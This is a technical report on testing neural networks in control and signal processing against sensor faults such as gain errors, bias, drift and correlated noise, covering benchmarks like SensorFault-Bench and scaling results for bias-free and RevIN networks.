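# Input perturbation tests for the robustness of neural networks in control and signal processing

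## What an input perturbation test measures

An input perturbation test measures how errors in the input affect the output of a trained neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the outputs match known answers. During the test, the tester keeps the weights fixed and changes the input by a known amount, say by adding random values or raising every reading by two per cent. The tester then records how the output changes. The networks in this report use signals from instruments for tasks such as forecasting a wind turbine's power, classifying heart signals or steering a vehicle.

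Engineers need such tests because data are often worse in service than in development. *A Formal Approach to Identifying the Impact of Noise on Neural Networks*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes the usual design cycle, in which engineers use clean data to train a network, tune it and check its accuracy, then install it where the data are noisy.

### From the physical quantity to the network

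A pressure sensor on a water pipe might feed a network that estimates the flow. At a pressure of 3 bar, the sensor produces 30 millivolts, which an amplifier multiplies by 100 to give 3 volts. A digitiser rounds the voltage to the nearest of a fixed number of levels. Software converts the result back into bar, then normalises it by subtracting the channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that channels with different units reach the network on a common scale. Metrologists call the path from sensor to output a measuring chain. The *measuring chain* entry in the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) gives the example of a microphone, attenuator, filter, amplifier and voltmeter.

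If the amplifier multiplies by 102 instead of 100, a pressure of 3 bar reads as 3.06 bar, and 5 bar as 5.10. This gain error grows with the signal. If instead the amplifier is right but the sensor puts out half a millivolt too much at every pressure, the amplifier turns that into 50 millivolts, and every reading is 0.05 bar too high. A constant offset like this is a bias. JCGM defines an instrument's bias as the average of repeated readings minus a reference value. The definition uses an average because single readings also contain noise, which varies randomly from one reading to the next.

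The digitiser adds errors of the same types. *The Importance of Data Converter Static Specifications* (Kester, 2008), a tutorial from the chipmaker Analog Devices, describes a converter as a straight line, D = K + GA, where A is the analogue signal and D the digital code. The offset error is the difference between K and its ideal value, and the gain error is the same difference for G. Rounding adds an error of up to half a step. A 10-bit converter with a 10-volt range has steps of 9.77 millivolts, so in the pipe example the rounding error is at most about 0.005 bar. According to All About Circuits, faults in filters, the voltage reference and other components increase the system's overall offset error, gain error or nonlinearity. A tester can therefore imitate much of the effect of a long chain by multiplying the reading, shifting it and adding noise.

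Two of these terms, "drift" and "bias", are used inconsistently. Drift is an offset that grows over time, and JCGM's entry for *instrumental drift* likewise describes a continuous or incremental change. However, *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses "Drift" for an offset across the whole input window, which is a bias. In machine learning, "bias" can also mean a constant inside the network or unfair treatment of people, and the Communications of the ACM article uses "training bias" for a network in which noise causes errors more often on one class of inputs than on another. In a perturbation test, "bias" means only the offset in an input channel.

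The test also depends on where in the processing chain the tester makes the change. If the pressure channel has a standard deviation of 1.41 bar, normalising turns a bias of 0.05 bar into about 0.035, so adding 0.05 after that step tests a larger fault than intended. PatchTST, one of the forecasting networks that Windmann and colleagues tested, normalises each input window separately and reverses the operation on its forecast. This removes a constant offset across the window before it reaches the weights, then restores it in full in the forecast. Adding the offset between those two steps would simulate a fault that no sensor produces.

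### The basic test

Here x is the input, f is the network with its weights frozen, δ is the perturbation and y is the true answer. The tester computes f(x) and f(x + δ), then compares them with each other and with y. This notation also covers gain scaling, since multiplying x by 1.02 is the same as adding δ = 0.02x.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, write out both comparisons for Gaussian noise, random values that follow a bell curve around zero. For n test inputs, the error under perturbation is

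MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ + δᵢ))²

and the movement of the output is

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ + δᵢ))².

MSE stands for mean squared error. Setting δ to zero in the upper formula gives the clean error, which is the baseline. Levene and Harris scale the noise to each feature's standard deviation and perturb only numeric features, because changing a category such as a patient's gender would alter what the record means.

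In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found that researchers had been comparing a network's output on a perturbed input with one of three references: the network's own output on the clean input, the true answer for the original input, or the true answer for the perturbed input. They favour the third, because only a mismatch with that answer guarantees that the network has made a mistake. But testers rarely have that answer because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, perturbed points usually come without labels.

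When a perturbation represents a sensor error, the network's output should be compared with the true answer for the original input. A misreading pressure sensor does not change the flow of water in the pipe, so the network should still output the true flow. Windmann and colleagues follow this rule in their benchmark. They corrupt the history that a forecaster receives but leave the value it must predict untouched, so any extra error comes from the fault. The rule fails if the perturbation represents a real event. If the pressure itself rises by half a bar, the flow rises too, and the network's output should rise with it.

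In all of these tests, the tester specifies the perturbation or draws it at random. An adversarial perturbation is an input change found by searching, within a size limit, for the one that harms the model most.

### Sensitivity and robustness

The two formulas measure sensitivity and robustness, which people often confuse. Sensitivity is how much the output changes per unit of input change, while robustness is how well the model keeps its performance under a stated set of perturbations.

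JCGM defines the sensitivity of a measuring instrument as the change in indication divided by the change in the quantity measured, and notes that it can depend on the value of that quantity. The same is true of a network, whose output may change a lot with pressure at 2 bar and hardly at all at 5 bar. A network with several inputs has one sensitivity, or slope, for each input, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. If a flow estimate rises by 2 litres per minute for each bar of pressure and falls by 0.1 for each degree of water temperature, the gradient is (2, −0.1). For small errors, the change in the output is approximately the sum of each slope multiplied by the error in its input. A pressure reading that is 0.5 bar too high therefore raises this estimate by 1 litre per minute, and a temperature reading that is one degree too high lowers it by 0.1.

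Testing robustness also requires knowing the true answer. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), in a draft standard on the statistical assessment of neural networks, defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance, and uses "stability" for an output that does not change under perturbation. It uses "sensitivity" for a looser condition, that outputs stay within a certain neighbourhood when the inputs vary. The distinction between robustness and stability matters in practice because measuring performance normally requires labelled data, while comparing outputs with each other does not.

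A small example shows how much the two can differ. The true flow is twice the pressure, and the test pressures are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 bar. Model A computes 2x + 0.2, where x is the measured pressure, so its output is 0.2 too high at every test pressure. Model B ignores its input and always outputs 6, the average flow. The sensor then develops a bias of +0.5 bar.

| | Model A: 2x + 0.2 | Model B: always 6 |
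|---|---|---|
| Clean MSE | 0.04 | 8 |
| Movement of the output (litres per minute) | 1 | 0 |
| MSE with the bias | 1.44 | 8 |
| Degradation (MSE with the bias ÷ clean MSE) | 36 | 1 |

Model B is perfectly insensitive, so its degradation is zero, and only a model that improves under the fault could do better. Model B is still useless, because model A's error is less than a fifth as large even with a faulty sensor. If the bias is −0.1 bar instead, model A's output moves by 0.2 to the true value, so its performance improves.

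The constant model is a common example in the literature on classifiers. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) notes that a constant function is robust by definition, if robust means only that the output doesn't change, but may not be accurate. Windmann and colleagues tested a less extreme case on road traffic data, a forecaster that repeats the previous day's readings. Its error grew by only 21 per cent under the fault that affected it most, but its clean error was 1.270, against 0.453 for PatchTST, which had the lowest clean error of the seven models and the second-largest degradation. Neither clean error nor degradation is enough on its own to choose a model. Levene and Harris sensibly conclude that a robustness figure is informative only if baseline performance is adequate, and they checked their own classifiers against published accuracies before running any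 perturbation tests.

### Stating the size of a perturbation

The number that sets how strong a perturbation is, its severity, can be an offset in bar, a gain error in per cent or the standard deviation of the noise. Signal engineers often prefer the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the signal divided by the power of the perturbation. Power here means the average of the squared values. Because the ratio covers a huge range, engineers give it in decibels (dB):

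SNR = 10 log₁₀ (signal power ÷ perturbation power).

At 0 dB, the perturbation has the same power as the signal. Each 10 dB increase divides the perturbation's power by 10, and each 20 dB increase divides its amplitude by 10.

The five test pressures vary around their average of 3 bar with a power of 2 bar². Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar has a power of 0.01 bar², so the ratio is 200 and the SNR is 23 dB. Someone who forgets to subtract the average before squaring the pressures gets a signal power of 11 bar² and an SNR of 30 dB for the same noise. Testers who report an SNR for a signal with a large constant level should say whether they subtracted the average.

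### Noise in the test and noise in training

Noise injection means adding random values to the input at test time. Many engineers also add noise during training, and some papers call that noise injection too, but its purpose is to produce a better network by changing the weights. The test measures how good the network is with its weights fixed.

In a typical recipe for time sequences, *Mamba-Assisted Non-Markovian Closure for Reduced-Order Modeling* (2026) adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005 to the normalised inputs during the middle 70 per cent of the training steps, and leaves the targets unchanged. The network learns to give the same answer for slightly different inputs, which helps later when it has to take its own predictions as input.

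Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, work out why this has an effect. They expand the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) around the clean input. The noise is as often positive as negative, so on average the slope term cancels and a curvature term remains:

average noisy loss ≈ clean loss + (σ²/2) × (sum of the loss's curvatures along each input),

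where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Training on noisy data thus penalises networks whose loss bends sharply around the training examples. Their experiments concern images only, but the expansion does not depend on that.

A network trained with noise still needs the test, preferably with perturbations that were not used in training. Training with zero-mean noise does not show how the network will respond to a constant bias in service. Windmann and colleagues reserve seven families of faults for training and score every model on eight others.

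### Physical units, lasting errors and feedback

Much of the research on robustness comes from image recognition, and not all of its methods suit control and signal processing. An image classifier outputs a label, which a perturbation either changes or leaves the same, so *TestifAI* (2026), a testing method for classifiers, scores robustness as the fraction of inputs on which the model remains correct. When a network estimates a flow rate, a perturbation nearly always changes the estimate slightly, so the tester needs to know how large a change, in litres per minute, the plant can tolerate. The inputs also have physical units, so the tester can compare a perturbation of 0.05 bar with the specifications in the sensor's data sheet.

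Errors in sensor data also persist over time. A classifier usually processes each photograph separately, whereas a miscalibrated sensor is wrong in the same direction at every time step, so averaging over time does not remove the error. Windmann and colleagues point out that a channel can stay biased, or stick at its last valid reading, and still look plausible.

Finally, the output may come back as input. Caltech's online textbook on feedback calls a system closed loop if its parts connect in a cycle, and open loop when something breaks that connection. An open-loop test runs the network on recorded inputs, and whatever the network answers, the next input is already on file. In a closed-loop test the output drives the system, real or simulated, that produces the next input. (Open-loop control is another matter. IEEE's *Closed Loop Systems* page describes it as applying a predetermined input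 without observing the result. A tester can perfectly well run an open-loop test on a controller built for feedback, by cutting the loop and playing recordings to it.)

Whether a test runs in closed loop or on recorded data can decide its result. If a thermostat's sensor reads one degree high, the thermostat will hold the room one degree too cold while its display shows the temperature the owner set. On recorded data, the same bias only makes the heater command slightly too low at each step, and the recorded temperatures don't change. Researchers on self-driving cars have run into this problem repeatedly. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes open-loop evaluation as reproducible and requiring few resources. But such evaluation cannot measure accumulating errors or a vehicle's ability to recover from them, and the survey treats open-loop scores only as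 auxiliary indicators.

ISO discusses closed-loop tests under the term "reachability", which refers to whether a system that acts on the network's output can end up in a given set of states, such as off the road. The inputs in these tests must form coherent sequences over time. The number of possible sequences is enormous, so a test that samples them can miss some that end badly.

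## Choosing perturbations that match real sensor errors

A gain, a bias and a noise level describe the everyday errors of most sensors. If x is the true value, the sensor's reading is

reading = g·x + b + n,

where g is the gain (1 for a perfect sensor), b is the bias and n is the noise. With g = 1.02 and b = 0.05 bar, a pressure of 3 bar reads as 3.11 bar before noise. Each term gives the tester one parameter to vary.

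*Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* (Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, 2009) traces such errors to physical causes in eight kinds of sensor. A piezoelectric accelerometer contains a crystal that produces a voltage under stress. If the bond holding the crystal weakens with age, less stress reaches the crystal and the gain falls below 1. A thermocouple measures temperature relative to a reference junction, so a change in the reference temperature biases every reading. Avram, Zhang and Campbell point out that temperature changes and vibration often cause both bias and excessive noise in the gyroscopes and accelerometers on small drones. A test of a drone controller should therefore include both.

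The gain can also be too high. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) simulates accelerometer faults that include both amplification and attenuation.

### Errors with a shape in time

Simulating other errors requires specifying a start time, a duration or a rate. The table lists the main errors of this kind, with causes taken mostly from work by Balaban and colleagues and by Windmann and colleagues.

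| Error | Typical cause | What the network receives | Parameters to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Ageing, long exposure to heat | The true value plus a growing offset | Rate, time since calibration |
| Spike | A wrongly decoded value | One or a few extreme readings | Height, length, frequency |
| Stuck reading | Failed component | The same value again and again | Duration, stuck value |
| Missing data | Maintenance, power cut, lost transmission | Whatever the software puts in the gap | Gap length, number of channels |
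| Timing error | Wrong clock, late records | Correct values at the wrong time | Delay or clock rate |

Drift is usually so slow that it looks like a bias over a short input window. Balaban and colleagues report that resistance thermometers exposed to high temperatures can drift by several degrees a year. At three degrees a year, the offset changes by only 0.03 degrees over the 96 hours of history that Windmann and colleagues give their forecasters. Their constant offset is therefore a reasonable way to simulate slow drift. Fast drift or a long input history requires a growing offset.

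Drift may also affect several channels together. According to *Automatic drift correction through nonlinear sensing*, sensors that drift because of the medium they measure are likely to drift at similar rates. A test that shifts one channel at a time misses this case, in which the readings are all wrong but still consistent with each other. Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy on which low battery voltage affected every temperature channel.

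To simulate a stuck sensor, the tester has to choose the value it reports. *Tureis* (2026), a study of smart-home sensors, allows this value to be inside or outside the normal range. Other software can easily catch an impossible value before it reaches the network, so plausible values deserve more of the testing effort.

When sensor data are missing, the network's input depends on how the software fills the gap. Windmann and colleagues repeat the last valid value, so the network receives a constant signal, much as it would from a stuck sensor. If the installed system interpolates or sends the network a flag for missing values, the test should do the same.

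Timing errors can leave every value plausible. Suppose the true readings are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. If a clock fault stretches the signal to twice its length, the network receives 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 over the same five steps.

### White and time-correlated noise

Noise injection usually draws each value independently of the last, which gives white noise. Time-correlated noise, such as flicker noise in electronics, stays high or low for a while. The power of flicker noise rises towards low frequencies. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026), a study of memory faults, models thermal noise as Gaussian, rounding errors as uniform and flicker noise with a 1/f power law. "Gaussian" and "uniform" describe the distribution of single values, while "1/f" describes how power is spread over frequencies, so Gaussian noise can be white or correlated.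 A test report should state which.

A simple recipe for correlated noise mixes the previous value with a fresh random one:

nₜ = φ·nₜ₋₁ + √(1 − φ²)·σ·wₜ,

where wₜ is white Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The square root keeps the standard deviation of n at σ for any φ between 0 and 1. Setting φ to 0 gives white noise, and at φ = 0.95 the noise keeps some memory of its past for about 20 steps.

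The difference matters because many networks average over time, explicitly or in effect. Averaging 100 readings reduces white noise to 0.10σ, but reduces correlated noise with φ = 0.95 only to 0.56σ. If the sensor's real noise is correlated in this way, a test with white noise would underestimate the error more than fivefold. White noise has the larger effect on a network that responds to the change from one reading to the next, because the noise in that change is 1.41σ for white noise and 0.32σ for correlated noise. Unless the tester knows which of these the network does, it is best to test with both kinds of noise.

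Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TS-Fault* that independent noise, however strong, cannot reproduce many real faults, because those faults have an onset and a decay, or disrupt the relationships between channels. Their benchmark also puts each fault where it should hurt the forecast most. It finds these places partly by hiding stretches of the history from a reference model and measuring how much the forecast changes. This helps find bad cases, but real faults can begin at any time, so the results overstate the average damage. Windmann and colleagues draw the starting times at random, which is better for estimating average performance.

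### Heart signals and radio

Some fields have characteristic sensor errors. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage through electrodes on the skin, and the wiring also picks up interference from mains electricity. The tester can imitate this interference by adding a sine wave at 50 or 60 hertz, depending on the country, and varying its amplitude and phase. Imitating baseline wander, a slow rise and fall of the whole trace as the patient breathes or moves, requires a much lower frequency.

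Muscle activity and electrode movement are harder to write as formulas, so researchers recorded them. Developers of ECG software have long used noise from the *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database*, which is part of PhysioNet, an online archive of medical signals. The researchers fitted physically active volunteers with standard ECG recorders and placed the electrodes on the limbs, in positions where the heart signal was not visible. According to PhysioNet, they assembled three half-hour noise records, one each for baseline wander, muscle noise and electrode motion.

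PhysioNet's MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database contains two clean ECGs with recorded electrode-motion noise added. It uses this type of noise because it can look like ectopic beats, which are heartbeats that start in the wrong place, and simple filters cannot easily remove it. Each ECG comes at six signal-to-noise ratios: 24, 18, 12, 6, 0 and −6 dB. Each step roughly doubles the amplitude of the noise, so the amplitude is about 32 times as high in the noisiest version as in the cleanest. Adding recorded noise works for any sensor whose noise the tester can record separately, and it preserves time structure that a formula might miss.

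A radio receiver produces two channels, I (in-phase) and Q (quadrature), which are the coordinates of a point on a plane. The point's distance from the centre gives the wave's strength, and its angle gives the phase. If the receiver's oscillator runs at a slightly different frequency from the transmitter's, the point rotates steadily. This error is called carrier offset, and the test parameter is the frequency difference. At a million samples per second, a difference of 1 kilohertz turns the point by 0.36 degrees per sample, or a full circle every 1,000 samples. Separate gain errors on the two channels cannot reproduce this rotation, because it moves part of the signal from one channel into the other.

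I/Q imbalance occurs when the in-phase and quadrature channels have different gains or are not exactly a quarter of a cycle apart. Its parameters are the gain ratio and the phase error. *Cross-Fitted Residual Utility for Primary-Preserving Cognitive Decision Correction in Automatic Modulation Classification* (Han, Cui and Li, 2026) used both errors to test a system that identifies the type of a radio signal. The test had 11 conditions in all, including simulated fading, in which copies of the wave arrive by different paths and interfere.

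### Converting gain and bias errors to decibels

Noise levels often come in decibels, while data sheets give gain errors in per cent and offsets in physical units. Converting them to an SNR puts all three on one scale. A gain error e adds δ = e·x to the signal, so the power of the perturbation is e² times the signal power P:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(P ÷ e²P) = −20 log₁₀|e|.

The signal power cancels, so the result is the same for every signal. A gain error of 2 per cent gives 34 dB, 10 per cent gives 20 dB and 50 per cent gives 6 dB.

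An offset b has power b², which gives

SNR = 10 log₁₀(P ÷ b²) = 20 log₁₀(√P ÷ |b|).

Here the signal-to-noise ratio depends on how much the signal varies. The five test pressures have a power P of 2 bar², so an offset of 0.05 bar gives 29 dB. If the pressure varied half as much, the same offset would give 23 dB. With the average subtracted, √P is the signal's standard deviation, so an offset of a tenth of a standard deviation always gives 20 dB.

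The gain formula holds only if P and δ refer to the same signal. A real gain error multiplies the constant level of a signal along with its variations. If the tester subtracts the average pressure when computing P but applies the 2 per cent error to the full readings, the SNR is 27 dB instead of 34 dB.

Errors with the same SNR can also do different amounts of damage, since averaging reduces white noise but not a bias. The decibel figure is useful for comparing the sizes of errors, but a test report should also give the original gain, offset or noise level.

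### Before or after normalisation

Applying a gain error to raw readings and applying it to normalised ones are different tests. Normalisation with the channel's average μ and standard deviation σ turns an average reading into zero. Multiplying zero by 1.02 leaves it at zero, whereas a real gain error of 2 per cent raises an average reading along with all the others. If z is the correct normalised value, a gain g on the raw reading turns it into

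g·z + (g − 1)·μ/σ.

The second term is a bias, and it can be much larger than the change in the first. For example, if a mains voltage has an average of 230 volts and a standard deviation of 2 volts, a gain error of 2 per cent raises an average reading by 4.6 volts, or 2.3 standard deviations. If the same 2 per cent error is applied after normalisation, a reading that is one standard deviation above the average rises by only 0.02 standard deviations.

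Bias and noise can be added before or after normalisation with the same result, provided the tester divides their size by σ when adding them afterwards. Other processing steps can still change the test. If software averages ten readings before passing them on, white noise from the sensor reaches the network with about a third of its original standard deviation. A sensor with a range of 0 to 10 bar cannot report 10.3 bar, so readings with a simulated bias must be kept within that range.

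The safest method is to add each error in physical units at the point in the measurement chain where it arises, then run all later processing as usual. Normalisation must still use the mean and standard deviation from training, because recalculating them from the perturbed data would remove most of a constant gain or bias error.

### The severity ranges of SensorFault-Bench

SensorFault-Bench, the benchmark by Windmann and colleagues, defines eight faults, each with a severity from 0 to 1. Sizes marked "SD" are in standard deviations of the channel's training data.

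| Fault | Quantity that changes | Severity 0 | Severity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Constant positive offset | 0 | 0.75 SD |
| Attenuation | Amplitude factor | 1 | 0.25 |
| Noise | Standard deviation of white Gaussian noise | 0 | 1 SD |
| Spike | Height of one positive spike per channel | 0 | 7.5 SD |
| TimeStretch | Stretching factor over half the window | 1 | 5 |
| TimeCompress | Stretching factor over half the window | 1 | 0.1 |
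| StuckSensor | Frozen share of the window | 0 | 1 |
| MissingData | Missing share of the window, all channels at once | 0 | 0.5 |

For every perturbation except MissingData, severity also sets the number of faulty channels. The lowest severities affect one channel, and the highest affects half of the continuous-valued channels, or 33 of 65 in the wind turbine data. The benchmark draws severities evenly between 0 and 1, so the average Drift offset is 0.375 standard deviations.

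The four faults that alter values have similar signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) at full severity. On a channel with a standard deviation of 1, an offset of 0.75 gives an SNR of 2.5 dB, as does an amplitude factor of 0.25, which is a gain error of 75 per cent. The single spike has an average power of 7.5² ÷ 96 = 0.59 over the 96 steps of the window, which gives an SNR of 2.3 dB. The noise has an SNR of 0 dB. Differences in a model's error under these four faults therefore come mainly from the shape of the fault.

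Windmann and colleagues describe the upper limits as standardised settings for stress testing and did not estimate them from how often faults occur in the field. They consulted published magnitudes where available, including aerospace biases of 1.2 to 60 per cent of the nominal value and gain factors of 0.3 to 0.7. But they apply Attenuation after normalisation, which shrinks a signal's swings without changing its average. On a channel like the mains voltage, whose average is large compared with its swings, a gain factor of 0.7 applied to the raw signal would do far more harm than the benchmark's 0.25.

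The eight faults also omit some common errors. Gains above 1 (up to 2), offsets that grow over time, and clipping, in which a sensor cuts off high and low values, appear only in a separate set of faults reserved for training. The noise is uncorrelated in time, and faults never occur together. Offsets and spikes are always positive, though a supplementary check with negative ones barely changed the models' rankings. Channels with discrete values, such as a valve that is open or shut, fail only when all the data go missing. *Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the benchmark, which included discrete sensors that report an invalid state or flip between two valid ones.

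Benchmarks can use very different fault ranges. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tests networks that estimate one quantity from sensors for others, such as a tyre's temperature from driving data. Its ten faults include growing drift and clipping. At severity 1, its bias is 3 standard deviations, four times the largest offset in SensorFault-Bench. Its gain rises from 1 to 3, while the gain in SensorFault-Bench falls from 1 to 0.25. It perturbs one channel at a time, also after normalisation. The limit of 3 comes from a rule of thumb for spotting anomalies, and the paper leaves open whether the models would rank the same at other limits. Readers therefore need to know the range to interpret a severity of 0.5.

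### Setting severity for a particular sensor

An engineer with one system to test can take the range from the sensor's data sheet. Suppose a pressure sensor with a range of 0 to 10 bar has these limits:

- gain error: ±1 per cent of the reading
- offset: ±0.5 per cent of the range, or 0.05 bar
- drift: 0.2 per cent of the range per year, or 0.02 bar
- noise: 0.02 bar

If the plant recalibrates its sensors every five years, drift can add 0.1 bar, for a total offset of 0.15 bar. The first test level then has a gain of 0.99 or 1.01, an offset of −0.15 or +0.15 bar and noise of 0.02 bar. The tester should try all four combinations of gain and offset, because a high gain and a negative offset partly cancel. Further levels at two, five and ten times these errors cover sensors that no longer meet their specification.

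The test pressures have a standard deviation of 1.41 bar, so 0.15 bar is about 0.11 standard deviations. For the same pressures, the largest Drift offset in SensorFault-Bench would be 1.06 bar, about seven times the 0.15 bar, and the largest bias of Brandt and colleagues would be 4.2 bar. A network that fails with errors that large may still work well with any sensor that meets its data sheet.

Some studies scale the noise to the signal instead. *EIDOS* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds Gaussian noise of up to 0.8 times the standard deviation of each series it forecasts. This allows comparison across data with different units, but it adds less noise to a signal that varies little than to one that varies a lot, whereas a sensor's noise is often the same for both. For a known sensor, a fixed noise level in physical units is usually more realistic.

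Test recordings already contain some noise, and the powers of independent noise sources add. To reach a total noise level of 0.05 bar RMS in data that already contain 0.03 bar RMS, the tester adds √(0.05² − 0.03²) = 0.04 bar RMS.

Records of real faults are better evidence than a data sheet. If a technician compares a sensor with a reference gauge at 1, 3 and 5 bar and the sensor reads 1.07, 3.11 and 5.15, a straight line through the points has a slope of 1.02, which is the gain, and an intercept of 0.05 bar, which is the bias. With many readings, the scatter around the line gives the noise level, and the correlation between successive errors gives φ. Repeating this for every sensor in a plant shows how the errors are distributed, and the tester can use the median and the 95th percentile as severity levels.

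Windmann and colleagues let users adjust the limits, the cap on faulty channels and the distribution of severities to fit such records. They also advise testing a model on recorded faults from the intended system before relying on it. These records may not exist, however. Balaban and colleagues found few recorded sensor faults and thought it was just as hard to produce particular faults on purpose, so they added simulated faults to measurements from a real actuator.

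## How noise, gain and bias change a network's output

The slopes of a network's output tell a tester roughly what a small sensor error will do, before any test. Suppose a network takes the last n readings from one sensor, x₁ to xₙ, and outputs a single number. Write cᵢ for the slope of the output with respect to reading xᵢ, and δᵢ for a small error in that reading. Then

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + c₁δ₁ + c₂δ₂ + … + cₙδₙ.

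This first-order approximation treats the network as linear near x. Noise, gain errors and bias each give different values of δᵢ.

| Error | Change in reading i | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, standard deviation s | Random | Random, with standard deviation s·√(c₁² + … + cₙ²) |
| Gain error e | e·xᵢ | e·(c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ) |
| Bias b | b | b·(c₁ + … + cₙ) |

The square root in the noise formula is the length of the gradient. It appears because the errors are independent, so they partly cancel and their variances add. A bias has the same sign in every reading, so the slopes themselves add. The gain formula contains the inner product of the gradient and the input, so its result depends on the readings as well as the slopes.

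Metrologists use the same formulas for measurement errors. The JCGM (2008) guide to measurement uncertainty gives the example of ten resistors in series, each calibrated against the same standard resistor with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Any error in the standard affects all ten equally, so the total uncertainty is 1 ohm. The formula for independent errors would wrongly give 0.32 ohm.

A noise test cannot replace a bias test, because positive and negative slopes cancel in the sum but not in the length. The sum can be anything from zero to √n times the length. For a window of 96 readings, a bias of 0.1 bar might therefore move the output almost ten times as far as the typical effect of 0.1 bar of noise, or not at all. Nor does a bias test limit the effect of noise, since slopes that add up to zero can be as steep as you like. (For a perturbation of fixed length, the worst direction is along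 the gradient itself, which is what an adversarial search looks for.)

### Two filters

Two simple filters treat bias and noise in opposite ways. One outputs the average of the last 16 readings, so each slope is 1/16. The slopes add up to 1 and the gradient's length is 1/4, so the filter passes a bias in full and cuts noise to a quarter. The other outputs the latest reading minus the one before. Its slopes are 1 and −1, which add up to 0, and its gradient's length is √2, so it removes a bias completely and raises noise by 41 per cent.

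The table shows both filters applied to the pressure sensor with the data-sheet limits given earlier. The average pressure over the 16 readings is 3 bar, and the pressure has just risen by 0.1 bar.

| | Average of 16 readings | Difference of two readings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 3 bar | 0.1 bar |
| Effect of 0.02 bar of noise | 0.005 bar | 0.028 bar |
| Effect of a 1 per cent gain error | 0.03 bar | 0.001 bar |
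| Effect of a 0.15 bar bias | 0.15 bar | 0 |

A bias within the data sheet's limits moves the averaging filter's output 30 times as far as the noise does, so the filter's excellent result in a noise test is not enough to show that it is robust. The difference filter gets a perfect result in a bias test, but that test does not measure the effect of noise, which amounts to 28 per cent of the filter's output.

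In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019), Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined networks that remove noise from photographs. The slopes of each output pixel with respect to the input pixels added up to one, so the network was computing a weighted average of nearby pixels. The average covered a wider area when the noise was stronger. Such a network suppresses noise very well, but if the camera makes the whole image slightly too bright, the output will be too bright by about the same amount.

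The difference filter has a counterpart in audio. Schlüter and Lehner (2018), in *Zero-Mean Convolutions for Level-Invariant Singing Voice Detection*, found that three singing detectors relied partly on loudness, because singing and sound level were correlated in common datasets. Their own network receives the logarithm of the sound's strength at each frequency. Since log(g·x) = log g + log x, a gain error in the microphone becomes a bias in the network's input. Schlüter and Lehner removed the dependence on level by forcing the weights of each first-layer filter to sum to zero.

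Unlike a filter's slopes, which are fixed, a network's slopes usually change with the input. For example, a network may average its inputs while the pressure is steady and respond to differences between them when the pressure jumps. The tester therefore has to calculate the effects of noise, gain and bias for many different inputs.

### Gain errors in networks without bias weights

For some networks, the effect of a gain error is known exactly, however large the error. Many networks consist of layers that multiply their inputs by weights, add them up and then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Most also add a constant in each layer, called a bias weight. Mohan and colleagues removed these constants and proved that the output then scales with the input:

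f(g·x) = g·f(x) for any positive gain g.

The proof goes layer by layer. Multiplying the input by g multiplies every sum in the first layer by g. This changes no signs, so the ReLU sets the same values to zero and multiplies the rest by g. The next layer's input is therefore also multiplied by g, and the same argument applies to each layer up to the output.

A flow estimator of this kind will read exactly 2 per cent high if its input is 2 per cent high. In a classifier of this kind, the same input error multiplies every class score by 1.02, so the highest score stays the highest and the label does not change. Testing the classifier's labels under gain scaling is therefore useful only for checking the test software.

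The result holds only if the gain is the same on every input, so it does not cover a fault in one of several sensors. The gain must also apply to the values that reach the first layer. If the software subtracts an average first, as in the mains voltage example, a gain error in the raw signal also adds a bias, and the output no longer scales with the gain.

Other components can also stop a network's output from scaling with its input. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* explains that its design uses LeakyReLU because it preserves scaling. LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, does not preserve scaling, and neither do normalisation layers that add a learned constant.

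With bias weights, a ReLU network is still linear over any region where the same ReLUs are active. There its output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant k, and as long as the gain error does not switch any ReLU on or off,

f(g·x) = g·f(x) − (g − 1)·k.

The constant can be hard to predict outside training conditions. Mohan and colleagues found that the constant in a denoiser with bias weights was small at the noise levels used in training but grew very sharply beyond them, where the denoiser also performed badly.

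### Forecasters that normalise each window

Many forecasters use reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), a method from Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*. It subtracts the mean m of the input window and divides by the window's standard deviation d. The network h makes a forecast from the normalised window, and the software then reverses both steps:

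f(x) = d·h((x − m)/d) + m.

If the sensor reports g·x + b instead of x, with a positive gain g, the window's mean becomes g·m + b and its standard deviation becomes g·d. The normalised window is

((g·x + b) − (g·m + b)) / (g·d) = (x − m)/d,

the same as before. The network therefore makes the same normalised forecast, and reversing the normalisation gives

f(g·x + b) = g·d·h((x − m)/d) + g·m + b = g·f(x) + b.

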